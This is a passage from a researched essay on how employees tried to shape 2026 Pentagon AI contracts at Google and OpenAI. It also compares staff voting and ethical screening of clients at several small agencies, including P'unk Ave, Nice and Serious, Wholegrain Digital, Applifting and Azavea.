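Organising across companies was a sensible answer to the objection that a rival will take any work one company refuses. But the signatories did not commit to any action, such as resigning or stopping work, if their leaders accepted the Pentagon's terms. They also worked at only two of the possible suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted "any lawful use", so the Pentagon would have had a model for its classified networks even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

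### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's red lines, and it claimed that its contract protected them. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Employees objected, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Within days the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

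At a staff meeting on 3 March, Altman told OpenAI employees that operational decisions belonged to the government, and he did not offer them a say in what the military did with the product. Four days later Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned. She said that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than they got.

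Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

Of the 2026 disputes, OpenAI's was the clearest case of a backlash making a company shift its position on the terms of a military contract, though OpenAI kept the client. It is hard to say how much of this the staff achieved, because a boycott of OpenAI's main consumer product directly threatened its income at the same time.

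### How Google reached its agreement

Google took two months longer to sign. Turner's writing is the only record of much of what happened inside the company in that time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | A Pentagon memo gives AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" | Turner; the appeals court confirms the month |
| Late February | About 250 Google researchers ask Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to stop any deal that crosses basic red lines | Turner and The New York Times |
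| 9 March | Dean and other Google researchers support Anthropic in a court brief | Public record |
| March | Senior managers say that Google won't accept "all lawful use" | Turner only |
| 1 April | Turner sends Hassabis his proposal for contract limits | Turner only |
| 27 April | Hundreds of employees write to Pichai; Google reportedly signs the agreement | Press reports |
| 4 May | The letter has about 1,000 signatures | An anonymous DeepMind researcher, in Fortune |

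The employees who wrote to Pichai on 27 April warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). About 600 employees had signed the letter by then. IBTimes UK reported that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed openly.

The signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work, mainly because Google might not know how the customer was using its technology. A cloud company can normally see some of what its customers do and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, as Microsoft did in 2025. But classified networks are separate from the supplier's own, and hardly anyone at the supplier may know what happens on them. Google could ban a use in the contract and never learn that the customer had ignored the ban.

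The letter's demand would also have ruled out harmless classified work, such as translation or planning supplies. Turner thought the letter set the wrong limit, but he signed it because he preferred that limit to none. His own proposal relied on a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides. Under it, if the government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would also have asked for the legal memoranda showing why each intended use was lawful. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected this, and says Google could then have walked away.

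The letter reached Pichai on the day Google signed, so it had little chance of changing the decision. But Google researchers had been making similar objections to their leaders since February, so the letter's late arrival does not explain why the employees failed.

Google obtained weaker limits than OpenAI had. Its agreement requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and gives it no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Bullock read this to mean that if a safeguard in the model stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that, on the available evidence, the agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

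Google defended its position in a staff memo, saying that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. The memo was reportedly by Kent Walker, the executive who had written to staff about the handover of Maven in 2019. Managers also argued that the Pentagon was getting only API access to commercial models, on industry-standard terms. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

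Turner thinks the phrase "API access" is misleading because it suggests that requests pass through Google, which could inspect them. He guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the military's own network, with no connection back to the company. Classified systems do have to be isolated from commercial ones, and if he is right, Google cannot see how the military uses the model.

The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said in Google's favour that models like Gemini are currently too slow and too large to run inside a drone. He was more concerned about later models. He thought the terms would be much harder to tighten once companies had handed over general-purpose AI under them.

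### Turner's plan to persuade Jeff Dean

Turner had decided in January that another petition would fail. He thought Google's executives had prepared for sit-ins and strikes, and would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. But AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He first thought he needed ten of them, then that one might be enough.

He had in mind Dean, Google's thirtieth employee and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had criticised ICE in public. Turner saw an advantage in relying on one person, because if several senior researchers agreed to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them large bonuses to stay. The rest would then not know who was still committed, and might stay as well.

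In 2018 Dean also signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and DeepMind itself signed it too. Turner reasoned that anyone who meant the pledge would have to leave if Google accepted "all lawful use", so Dean would only need to tell Pichai this before the company signed.

The February letter to Dean was part of this plan, because it showed him that researchers would support him. Turner says that several senior employees also signalled that they would take a firm stand if Dean did. Turner then spent his holiday writing the 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for if Pichai said he wanted Dean to stay.

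The proposal had two standards. Google's AI would not go into systems that select and attack targets unless people had appropriate control over each attack, with an exception for defences against incoming munitions. It would also not turn bulk data into intelligence about individuals who were not already under investigation. A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by ten days at most. Google's cloud business would have two of the seats. Turner included provisions he expected to give up in negotiation, such as a right to take disputes to the board.

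Ordinary employees would have had no vote, and the arrangement's strength depended almost entirely on the chief scientist.

Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. Turner then took the proposal to Hassabis, also without success.

### How far other evidence supports Turner

Turner warns readers that they cannot verify his accounts of private conversations. They have only his word for the managers' assurances, the lunch, the senior employees' offers of support and the exchange with Hassabis. He says he quotes nobody's private words without permission, so readers get his summaries instead. Other records confirm the letter to Dean, Dean's support for the court brief, and the terms of the final agreement as the press reported them.

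The best independent evidence that staff had some effect is a New York Times report from 18 March, which *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes. According to the report, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protests. A former official said the Google signatures on the brief had added to the concern, since Google might back out again. Turner had recruited Dean and nearly half of the company's other signatories, so he can reasonably claim a part in this. The Pentagon seems to have worried about Google's employees more than Google's leaders did, but only for a few weeks.

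Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal but did not threaten to leave. He infers that Dean made no such threat because he thinks the agreement would otherwise contain some binding limits. That inference is not safe, because Pichai could have doubted a threat or decided that losing Dean would be less damaging than a fight with the government.

Dean did leave in August. Turner then added a note to his essay under the heading "Jeff Dean later left Google, honoring his pledge". The evidence does not fully support that heading, and Turner concedes in the note that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon deal. According to the press report he quotes, "4 of Google's Top AI Brains Are Leaving", Dean and his colleagues were founding a start-up and wanted the fun and freedom of it. Dean had also stayed for more than three months after Google signed the deal.

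The same report supports one of Turner's assumptions. Dean said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep the group, so Google evidently did not want to lose them. It is unknown whether Google would have given up the Pentagon agreement to keep them, because no one is known to have made it choose.

Hassabis has instead defended staying and building trust with Google's leaders. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, he says that a governance board would probably fail under real pressure, while a leader inside the company can help decide what to do when a safety issue arises. Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but he was in that position in April, and the agreement still contains no binding limit on weapons or surveillance.

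Turner also looked for help outside Google. In February he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, to mobilise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Russell told the association's conference that members would probably vote on a statement in support of Anthropic if time allowed, but the vote never took place. According to Turner, the association's interim director gave several reasons, including the need for more time to draft a statement.

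### The resignations

Turner resigned after the signing with no other job lined up. When he published his essay in the summer, he knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer. Mayrhofer, whose departure Collins reported in June, was the director in charge of platform security for Android, Google's phone software. Andreas Kirsch left DeepMind in early October, and Sofia Liguori left on 20 October.

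Liguori had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She objected to work done elsewhere in the company, so an opt-out from military projects would not have helped her. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She told Breese that when she posted news articles about Nimbus on internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language. She stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned almost six months later.

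Other people may have left for similar reasons without saying so. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that many who felt strongly about the company's change of position had left, according to Slashdot. Another said that more might follow, but that "a pipeline of people" early in their careers could replace them. Only a handful of resignations involve a named person and a stated link to the military contracts. Biddle notes that a wave of other AI researchers quit in 2026 over fears that AI might turn against humanity, but those resignations should not be counted here.

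The departures were spread over about six months, all after Google had signed the contract. Google could replace people one at a time and never had to weigh losing the whole group against keeping the contract.

They did help to change one company rule, the lifelong ban on criticism that Liguori broke when she spoke to the press. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that DeepMind researchers protested in early November that the ban could also silence warnings about the dangers of AI, and that Google said it would ease the terms for new employees. According to Breese, a Google executive also told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it. People who have already signed the clause depend on Google to keep that promise. If it does, people who resign in future should be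 able to tell the public more, though the Pentagon agreement remains unchanged.

### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

In June 2018, about three months after Maven became public, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. More than seven months after the April 2026 agreement, Google had shown no sign of backing away from it.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
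| Value to Google | About $15 million over 18 months | Unclear; an earlier Pentagon award, in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million |
| Staff letter | About 4,000 signatures in a workforce of about 85,000 | About 1,000 in a workforce of about 190,000 |
| Competitors | Others could take over the work | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| Secrecy | News spread on internal mailing lists | No internal announcement, and staff cannot see the use |
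| Government pressure | No known threat | A competitor labelled a supply-chain risk eight weeks earlier |
| Job market | Strong demand for engineers | Layoffs, though leading researchers are still scarce |
| Leaders' views | Nervous about publicity | "Proudly" works with the military |

The size of the contracts explains little about why executives wanted them. Maven brought in less than 0.01% of the parent company's yearly revenue, and the 2025 award would bring in only about 0.05% even if Google earned the full $200 million in a single year. In both cases, executives probably cared more about later contracts.

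Competition made a refusal less useful to the objectors, because the Pentagon had other suppliers and wanted more. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its research and engineering, said that it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. Google could also defend its decision by pointing out that nearly all its competitors had agreed. But Google had rivals in 2018 too, and Palantir later took over much of Maven, so competition alone can't explain the change.

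There is better evidence that organising had become harder. Laura Nolan, a namesake of Nolan's who resigned from Google over Maven, said in an interview with Nolan that the company had learned from that protest and had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. That would help explain why the share of staff who signed was about a ninth of the 2018 share, although some people surely knew about the deal and approved of it. Secrecy doesn't explain why Google overrode the objections that reached its leaders.

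The job market probably made fewer people willing to take a risk. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and the DeepMind researcher said that automation had made it harder to organise the kind of pushback that ended Maven. Both were describing what they saw, and nobody has measured the effect. The public had also directed much of its anger over military AI at OpenAI by the time Google signed, and Google's users did not organise a comparable boycott.

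The objectors themselves favour government pressure as the explanation. Hegseth's threats against Anthropic are documented, and Google had reason to fear similar treatment because it had many government contracts and antitrust cases to defend. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos warning that if the label on Anthropic stood, the government could use the same threat in every later negotiation. Microsoft filed a brief for Anthropic, but Google did not. Still, no published document shows that fear of the label decided the matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who used to work at Google, suggested in April 2025 that the company had changed its weapons policy because it worried about ill-treatment by the Trump administration, but he said he was speculating.

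The change in the leaders' own position is better documented, and it came first. Google removed weapons from its list of excluded uses in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum to Anthropic. Hassabis later told an interviewer that the world had become much more dangerous, that democratic values might not prevail, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. Employees in 2026 faced executives who had spent a year publicly arguing for military work, whereas the executives they put pressure on in 2018 were already uneasy about Maven.

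Anthropic's refusal also makes it harder to argue that Google had no choice. Anthropic received the threat directly, in the same market and with the same competitors ready to replace it, and Amodei still refused. The comparison is imperfect because Google is much larger and has more government business to lose, but it shows that a supplier could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and stay in business.

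## Staff scores and votes on new clients

Some small consultancies ask all their staff about a prospective client before agreeing to any work. Employees then don't first learn about a contract from the press, and the firm loses only potential work if it refuses. P'unk Ave, a web design firm in Philadelphia, used a scoring system for this, which its co-founder Geoff DiMasi explains in *A List Apart*'s "Living up to Your (Business) Ideals". He called it AMP, for autonomy, mastery and purpose, the three things the writer Daniel Pink thinks motivate people in skilled jobs.

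P'unk Ave posted the details of each potential project in Basecamp, an online workspace for teams. Everyone on the staff could comment and rate the project from 1 to 5 on autonomy, mastery and purpose. Autonomy meant whether the client would respect the firm, trust it and take its advice. Mastery meant whether the staff would have time to do the job well and improve their skills. Purpose meant whether the staff and the client both understood what the project was for and what impact it would have, and whether the staff felt aligned with that impact. The firm looked for a total of at least 12 out of 15. It would consider a project that scored 10 or 11, but nothing lower.

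Purpose is only a third of the total score, so pleasant, skilled work can make up for a weak purpose. The table shows the results for five invented projects under this rule, then with an added requirement that purpose score at least 3.

| Autonomy | Mastery | Purpose | Total | P'unk Ave's rule | With a minimum of 3 on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | Meets the target | Rejected |
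| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Meets the target | Meets the target |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | Considered | Rejected |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Considered | Considered |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | Rejected | Rejected |

The first project meets the target because the client is agreeable and the work is interesting, though staff see little point in it. The firm turns down the last project, which would do something staff care about a great deal, because the client is difficult and in a hurry.

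Of the 125 possible combinations of ratings, 20 reach the target of 12. Only one of those, the 5, 5 and 2 in the table, has a purpose rating below 3, so the extra rule would rarely affect a project that meets the target. It would matter more for projects that total 10 or 11, which the firm considers individually, because 8 of the 33 combinations with those totals have a purpose rating below 3. DiMasi doesn't say who makes the final decision on these projects.

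A minimum purpose score would screen out harmful work only if the rating measured harm. DiMasi's example of a low purpose score is a client whose webmaster deals with the firm without the organisation's leaders. A cigarette maker with committed leaders and a clear plan would avoid that problem, and staff could mark it down only for its impact. A firm that wants to screen out harmful work would do better to ask about harm separately.

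DiMasi also doesn't explain how the firm combined people's totals. If it averaged them, nine people could give a project 13 and a tenth could give it 3, the lowest possible total, and the project would still score 12. Because people posted their scores openly, anyone who disliked a project the founders wanted had to say so in front of them.

According to A List Apart, P'unk Ave turned down projects with low scores, stopped working with some existing clients, and increased its revenue in the long run, though DiMasi gives no figures. He believes the score helped by making staff more committed to their projects. That may be right, but a firm also needs plenty of enquiries before it can be choosy.

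### The Moral Compass at Nice and Serious

Nice and Serious, a London creative agency that makes films, animations and campaigns, gave its staff a vote with a fixed pass mark. It isn't a technology company, but it chooses its clients project by project, as a software consultancy does. Tom Tapper and Ben Meaker founded it in 2008. In the agency's *Businesses don't have a moral compass, people do*, Tapper recalls that seven years later they were taking on "vacuous briefs" (a brief is a client's description of the work it wants) to keep money coming in, and their staff objected. He and Meaker had been choosing the briefs themselves, and Tapper decided that the stress of running a business was clouding their judgement.

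The agency built an app called the Moral Compass. When someone enters a new brief, the app notifies the team, and each person votes anonymously on how well the brief fits the agency's statement of purpose. The app combines the votes into a percentage, and the agency must decline any brief that scores 50% or less.

In *Agency growth stories*, Busby (2018) asked Tapper how it felt to no longer have the final decision. Tapper replied that the agency had turned down a lot of work, including big contracts he would rather have taken for financial reasons. If so, the vote led the agency to refuse work its founder would have accepted. Polaroid's employee committee never had to change a founder's decision, because it recommended what Edwin Land already wanted.

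The interview appeared in a section of a marketing magazine that agencies pay to join, and a story about refusing money makes an ethical agency look good. The Media Leader's *Reject or accept?* reported that one of the rejected briefs came from Airbus, the aerospace and defence company. Wright (2022), in *What if your business had a Moral Compass?*, describes a talk in which Tapper said that staff had voted against work even during the pandemic, when the agency was under pressure to accept whatever it could get. Wright is Tapper's friend and heard the story from him, so it doesn't independently confirm the interview. Nobody has published the value of the work that the agency refused.

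The vote also led clients to provide more information. Tapper told Busby that prospective clients often sent extra material on the impact of their campaigns when the agency warned them about the vote. Google's staff had no such material on the Pentagon's plans when they objected to the classified agreement. But a client that wants the agency's help will naturally send flattering evidence, so somebody still has to check it.

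Nice and Serious has reported that it earned nothing from clients mainly involved in arms, fossil fuels, tobacco, gambling and several other sectors. This is consistent with the vote working, but given the agency's reputation, it probably gets few enquiries from tobacco companies anyway. Its clients include large consumer companies such as Unilever, Mars and IKEA, so staff have not used the vote to keep out big business.

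### How an average can hide a split

Tapper describes people voting on how well a brief fits the agency's purpose, which suggests a scale rather than a yes or no. Suppose ten employees each choose a number from 0 (no fit) to 100 (perfect fit), and the app averages the numbers. The votes below are invented.

| Votes | Average | Result | Employees who voted above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 60 | 60% | Pass | 10 |
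| Five at 100, five at 20 | 60% | Pass | 5 |
| Four at 100, six at 40 | 64% | Pass | 4 |
| Six at 60, four at 10 | 40% | Fail | 6 |

The first two briefs get the same score. Everyone is mildly in favour of the first, while half the team thinks the second is a poor fit and may have to work on it anyway. The third brief passes and the fourth fails, although most of the staff lean the other way on each.

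An average gives more weight to people who feel strongly. That suits questions of conscience, where four people may find a project intolerable and six may only moderately like it. But it also rewards exaggeration. If the six people who voted 40 on the third brief had all entered 0, the average would have fallen from 64% to 40% and the agency would have refused the work. Since the vote is anonymous, nobody would have had to defend those zeros. A yes-or-no vote makes exaggeration impossible, but it counts a slight doubt the same as a serious objection.

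An agency could keep the average but also reject a brief if, for instance, more than a fifth of voters score it below 25. The second brief would then fail. Even without such a rule, managers could check how the votes are spread before assigning people to the project, if the app shows the spread.

Each person's influence on the average also depends on turnout. In early 2026, the agency's website showed about two dozen people, including the two founders. If they all vote, one person can move the average by up to about four points, and the founders together by about eight. If only six people vote, including both founders, the founders can move it by up to 33 points. Tapper doesn't mention a minimum turnout.

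### Why Wholegrain Digital dropped its staff vote

Wholegrain Digital is a web agency that also advises clients on reducing the environmental impact of their websites. For years it sorted enquiries into green, red and grey groups. It gave priority to green clients, which had a positive social or environmental mission. It refused red ones, such as fossil fuel, tobacco, gambling and arms companies, even when it needed the money. All other clients were grey, and the agency decided on them case by case.

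In *We've improved our ethical screening policy*, Greenwood (2024), one of the agency's two founders, describes two cases that exposed problems with this policy. In 2023 an organisation that was about to host a major global event asked for help making its websites greener. The agency had more or less agreed to the first stage when some employees raised concerns about the organisation's reputation. A small group reviewed the evidence and decided to finish that stage and do no more. Greenwood calls this a soft rejection and says it "didn't feel good".

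The second enquiry came from a charity that helped people in need but had links to one of the red industries. The people handling it could not agree, so they asked the whole team to vote. The rounded result was 36% in favour, 36% against and 29% unsure. Employees also left anonymous comments, and Greenwood found the arguments on each side equally valid. He writes that it was not the first time a team vote had merely confirmed the dilemma.

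The smallest number of voters that could produce those percentages is 14, with five for, five against and four unsure. If that was the turnout, one undecided person could have broken the tie.

A firm can act on a tied vote if it has decided beforehand what a tie means. Equal numbers for and against come to 50%, whether unsure votes count as halfway or not at all, and under the Moral Compass's pass mark Wholegrain would have declined the charity's work. If the agency had required a majority against a project to refuse it, it would have accepted the work on the same votes. Wholegrain had no rule for ties, and Greenwood acknowledges that it lacked a clear way to resolve the matter.

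Wholegrain then took the decision away from the team. One person now checks each enquiry against a shorter red list and a set of grey criteria. The grey criteria include links to red industries, past accusations of poor practice, a base in a country with an authoritarian government, and a bad "gut feeling". If any of these raises a concern, the senior leadership team votes by simple majority, after more research if needed. Greenwood thought this would be quicker, and that involving more people had often failed to settle the question.

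The research is an improvement, because some of the undecided employees may have needed more facts, and it is easier for one person to collect them than for a whole team to investigate. But leaders can also split evenly. For such cases, Wholegrain Digital's *Ethical Screening Policy* gives the founders one deciding vote between them or, depending on the size of the job and whether the founders are available, gives a vote to the person handling the enquiry. The agency could have added a similar tie-break to the staff vote, so the tie alone did not require a decision by its leaders, though it may have had good reasons to prefer one.

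Employees can still suggest changes to the policy, and the person handling an enquiry can ask colleagues for help. An employee who objects to a particular client now has to persuade the leaders, and has less time to do so. Greenwood writes that once the leaders have decided, the agency will reconsider the decision only when it bids for a new contract with that client. In the first dispute, employees raised their concerns late but still got the agency to limit the work.

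### One objection is enough at Applifting

Applifting, a software company in Prague, publishes a rule that lets one employee stop a project. Anyone who wants to bring in new business, including the owners, has to write a short summary of it. Everyone can then comment on the proposal, support it or reject it. Applifting's criteria include whether the app is ethical, whether it would improve somebody's life, how it would use data, and whether it makes business sense. If anyone disagrees, colleagues meet them in person to discuss it, since some objections turn out to be misunderstandings. If one person remains categorically opposed, the company gives up the project.

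That gives every employee a veto, and on paper it is the strongest of these systems. It also becomes less practical as a company grows. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of being categorically opposed to a given project. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of the number of employees. This is 82% for a team of 20 but 13% for a team of 200, roughly the number of employees and contractors that TechBlast gives for Applifting.

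Real objections cluster around the same few projects, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, a company of 200 can grow under this rule only if absolute objections are very rare or people keep them to themselves. Having to meet in person may discourage some people from making an absolute objection. An objector has to give up anonymity and explain to colleagues, possibly including an owner, why the company should lose a contract. For a new recruit, that could be much harder than voting anonymously at Nice and Serious, although the anonymous vote has far less power.

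### Who sets the question and who can suspend the vote

| | P'unk Ave | Nice and Serious | Wholegrain Digital's 2023 poll | Applifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Autonomy, mastery and purpose, chosen by the founders | Fit with the agency's statement of purpose | Whether to take the charity's work | Whether the project meets the company's criteria |
| Who takes part | All staff | All staff | The team | Everyone |
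| Anonymous? | No | Yes | Comments were | No |
| Threshold | Target of 12, floor of 10 | 51% | None | One categorical objection |
| People who are unsure or don't vote | The firm waits for everyone | No published rule | Counted as unsure, with no rule on the effect | Silence lets the project go ahead |
| Published limit on founders suspending it | None | None | None; leaders replaced it | None |

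The wording of the question can decide a vote. In 2018 Nice and Serious asked its staff whether the brand wanted to have a positive impact and whether the project would have one. According to later accounts, staff voted on how well the brief fitted the agency's purpose. A film about an oil company's new wind farm could score well on the project question and badly on the brand question. The 2018 questions let staff clearly object to the oil company as a client, but the later one leaves each voter to decide whether the client's other business counts. The consultancy Public Digital (2022) tells its staff to judge the proposed work and not the client, much as Azavea did when it accepted water projects from the Army Corps of Engineers.

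All four systems also require a supplier to describe the work to everyone who takes part, which it could not do with a classified contract. It could at most ask its staff whether to accept classified work at all.

None of the four firms has published a rule that prevents its founders from suspending the system. Wholegrain's leaders replaced the staff vote, and Greenwood doesn't mention asking the staff to approve the change. He did explain his reasons publicly, in more detail than Google did when it removed its ban on weapons. Nice and Serious has promised to follow its staff vote, but that promise depends on the founders' willingness to keep it.

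Dropping the vote would still hurt Nice and Serious, because it advertises the Moral Compass to clients and job applicants, and people who joined partly for the vote might leave. Ignoring a single result would be awkward too, because everyone on the staff would know that they had voted. A founder who expects to be tempted by a lucrative brief can use a public promise like this to make it harder to give in. Tapper's own explanation is similar. He wanted a check on decisions that he and Meaker were making under financial pressure.

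Applifting shares some power more formally. Its *Work for a company, where people lead themselves* describes a six-member Council of Elders, made up of one owner and five people elected by their colleagues. If the council could block a change to the rules on new projects, the owners would need support from elected members to abolish the veto. The company calls the council its only authority, but owners normally keep legal powers that an internal body can't remove.

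### Which systems have lasted

Most of what is known about these systems comes from founders or the firms themselves, who have a commercial interest in looking principled. None of the firms has published how many projects its staff considered, how many they rejected, or how often the decision went against the founders. Firms that tried a similar system and dropped it are also unlikely to have written about it. Greenwood's article is valuable partly because he admits that a vote did not work.

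P'unk Ave may not have kept using its AMP score after its founders left. Technical.ly (2019) reported that DiMasi and his partner, Alex Gilbert, were moving to a new company built around their website software, Apostrophe. They kept their ownership of P'unk Ave, which then had about 20 employees, and appointed new managers. In 2021 Yes&, a Washington marketing agency whose clients included government agencies, bought P'unk Ave and took on all its staff. Yes& praised the firm's commitment to "doing good work with good people" but did not mention the AMP score, which it had no published obligation to keep.

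The Moral Compass has lasted longest. Early in 2026, about eleven years after building the app, Nice and Serious still said on its website that everyone could vote on new briefs. The agency has had less success in getting others to adopt the idea. The Media Leader reported that several other agencies, including MullenLowe Salt, were testing the app, and that larger ones such as Ogilvy had shown interest. Tapper admitted that agencies found it daunting, and suggested that they were scared of what their staff would tell them. No agency of Ogilvy's size is known to have let a staff vote decide which clients it takes.

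Wholegrain's replacement policy was still in force in July 2026. The agency still refused work without the staff vote. Greenwood wrote that it had turned down several enquiries in the first few months of testing the policy. However, employees no longer have a formal way to stop a project that the leaders like.

Only Applifting, of the four, has accounts from employees, though they are anonymous and favourable. In Glassdoor's *Truly transparent and honest culture sets this agency apart* (2021), a designer wrote that staff discussed and voted on every matter in meetings open to the whole company. In April 2026 another reviewer praised the chance to voice opinions but said some processes were "lacking or not always enforced". A third reviewer warned in the title of Glassdoor's *Building a culture where everyone is heard is empowering* (2026) that hearing everyone can slow the company down. None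 of the three mentions anyone using the veto.

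## Review panels and guidelines where leaders keep the final decision

After Wholegrain Digital ended its staff vote, its leaders decided hard cases. Azavea's leaders had always done so. By 2018 its founder and chief executive, Robert Cheetham, had been discussing project choices with colleagues for more than fifteen years. From around 2015, questions about these choices came up more often in his monthly office hours and in job interviews. He thought this was partly because the company was growing fast and partly because workers had become more willing to question the purpose of their work. After another such discussion, about a research project, he wrote long guidelines and shared them with staff. About a year later, after the 2018 protests at Google, Azavea published a summary.

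The guidelines consisted of questions, principles and case studies, with no score or pass mark. The table lists the main questions and applies them to the work on GeoTrellis, the open-source library that Azavea improved with Defense Department money. Cheetham didn't publish his answers, so the last column is inferred from what he wrote about the project.

| Subject | What Azavea asked | GeoTrellis |
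|---|---|---|
| Client | Does the client know what it wants, and do we trust it? | Azavea worked for another contractor, not directly for the department |
| Technology | Will the work improve our open-source software and advance the field? | Yes |
| Impact | Will it do some civic, social or environmental good without compromising our values? | Unclear, because anyone can use the library |
| People | Are colleagues keen to do it, and do they have time? | Some opposed all work for the department |
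| Relationships | Will it lead to a useful partnership or a new client? | Possibly |
| Financial risk | Will it make a profit, or is the risk worth taking? | It paid for software that Azavea had largely funded itself at first |
| Reputation | Will we be proud of it? | Staff could reasonably disagree |

The technical and financial answers favour the project, while the ethical ones are uncertain. P'unk Ave's staff could have added up their ratings and checked whether the total reached 12. At Azavea, two people could have answered every question identically and still disagreed about the project, so an executive had to weigh the answers. Cheetham acknowledged that his principles would sometimes conflict and that no single one was a litmus test.

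### Red lines and the cases between them

Azavea had some fixed limits. It refused to work on weapons systems, warfighting, or anything that would violate privacy, human rights or civil liberties. It also refused projects involving classified data or requiring a security clearance, and it warned job applicants who held a clearance that the company wouldn't help them keep it. Google's employees asked for a ban on classified work in April 2026 but didn't get one. The ban was easier for Azavea because it mostly did not pursue defence and intelligence agencies, although they were the world's biggest spenders on mapping technology.

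The limits did not settle the GeoTrellis case, because a library for processing satellite images isn't a weapons system. Azavea therefore set the three conditions described earlier, on open-source licensing, security clearances and civilian uses. These conditions restricted what Azavea's own staff would do, but had much less effect on how the military could use their work. Many features for analysing satellite images have a clear civilian use but can also serve the military. Software that compares two pictures of the same place, for example, can find flooded houses or newly parked tanks. The open-source licence made the improvements available to aid agencies, but also to every army. The ban on clearances kept Azavea's engineers out of secret work, but also meant they would probably never learn how the military used the library.

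Cheetham answered that Azavea couldn't control how an open-source library was used, and that it would be "sanctimonious" to refuse money for improving one. That is a fair reply to someone who fears a particular use, since the Pentagon could have taken the existing code and paid another firm to extend it. But it doesn't answer the colleagues who objected to the Pentagon itself. Cheetham believed that the country needed an effective military, though he often objected to how the country had used it.

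He drew a similar distinction over fossil fuels. Azavea turned down at least two large projects for private firms that wanted to start or expand fracking in ways that would harm local water supplies and communities. But it wrote a proposal for a public watershed authority that wanted software to score fracking's damage to ecosystems in order to reduce that damage. The company would not help choose the site of a new pipeline or well, but it might help prevent spills from an existing pipeline, and it was willing to work on an oil company's wind turbines. An employee could object that fewer spills make a pipeline cheaper to run and easier to defend in public. The guidelines rightly had employees consider the likely outcome of the work, but executives made the final judgment about it.

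Cheetham also described overruling his staff, though without naming the clients. Azavea sold Cicero, its product for finding and contacting elected officials, to campaign groups across the political spectrum. Some colleagues asked why the company was serving an organisation whose position they found immoral. Cheetham often shared their view of the organisation but kept the customer. He thought helping citizens reach their representatives mattered more than which side they were on, and that software firms loyal to one party were damaging American politics. The employees did not get the outcome they wanted, but he gave them a reason they could dispute and that would apply equally to customers they liked.

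Cheetham left open whether Azavea should donate part of the revenue from projects with some unavoidable harm to a charity working to reduce that harm, much as companies pay for tree planting to offset their emissions. He worried that a donation could seem to excuse bad projects and make them easier to accept.

### Precedents written by the chief executive

The two dozen or so case studies were probably the most useful part of the guidelines for an employee who wanted to change a decision. Each gave the background of a difficult project and explained how Azavea had decided. Where relevant, Cheetham added whether he later thought the decision had been right.

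A record like this makes it harder for a leader to be inconsistent. Suppose Azavea had refused a project because it would have helped a police force track people, and two years later received a similar enquiry with a larger budget. An employee could ask what had changed. If the only difference was the money, the executives would have to admit it or find a better argument. Employees who joined after the first decision could ask this too, if they could read the record.

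Cheetham chose which cases to include and wrote the verdicts, which he called his own perspective as chief executive. A colleague who lost an argument might have described it differently. A firm could make such a record less one-sided by letting someone who opposed the decision add a paragraph. Outsiders also cannot compare the unpublished cases with the published principles.

### The team, and the people who leave it

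Azavea gave special weight to the views of the team that would build the software. If that team had six people, they would have more influence than fifty colleagues elsewhere in the company. This is defensible if the main concern is conscience, because the six would do the work, but it gives little weight to employees who object to what their company does as a whole.

Who chooses the team also matters. A manager who expects objections can assign people who don't mind the project, then truthfully report that the team supports it. An opt-out can have the same result without any manipulation, because the people who object leave the team. A company that both consults the team and allows opt-outs should ask the original team for its view before anyone opts out.

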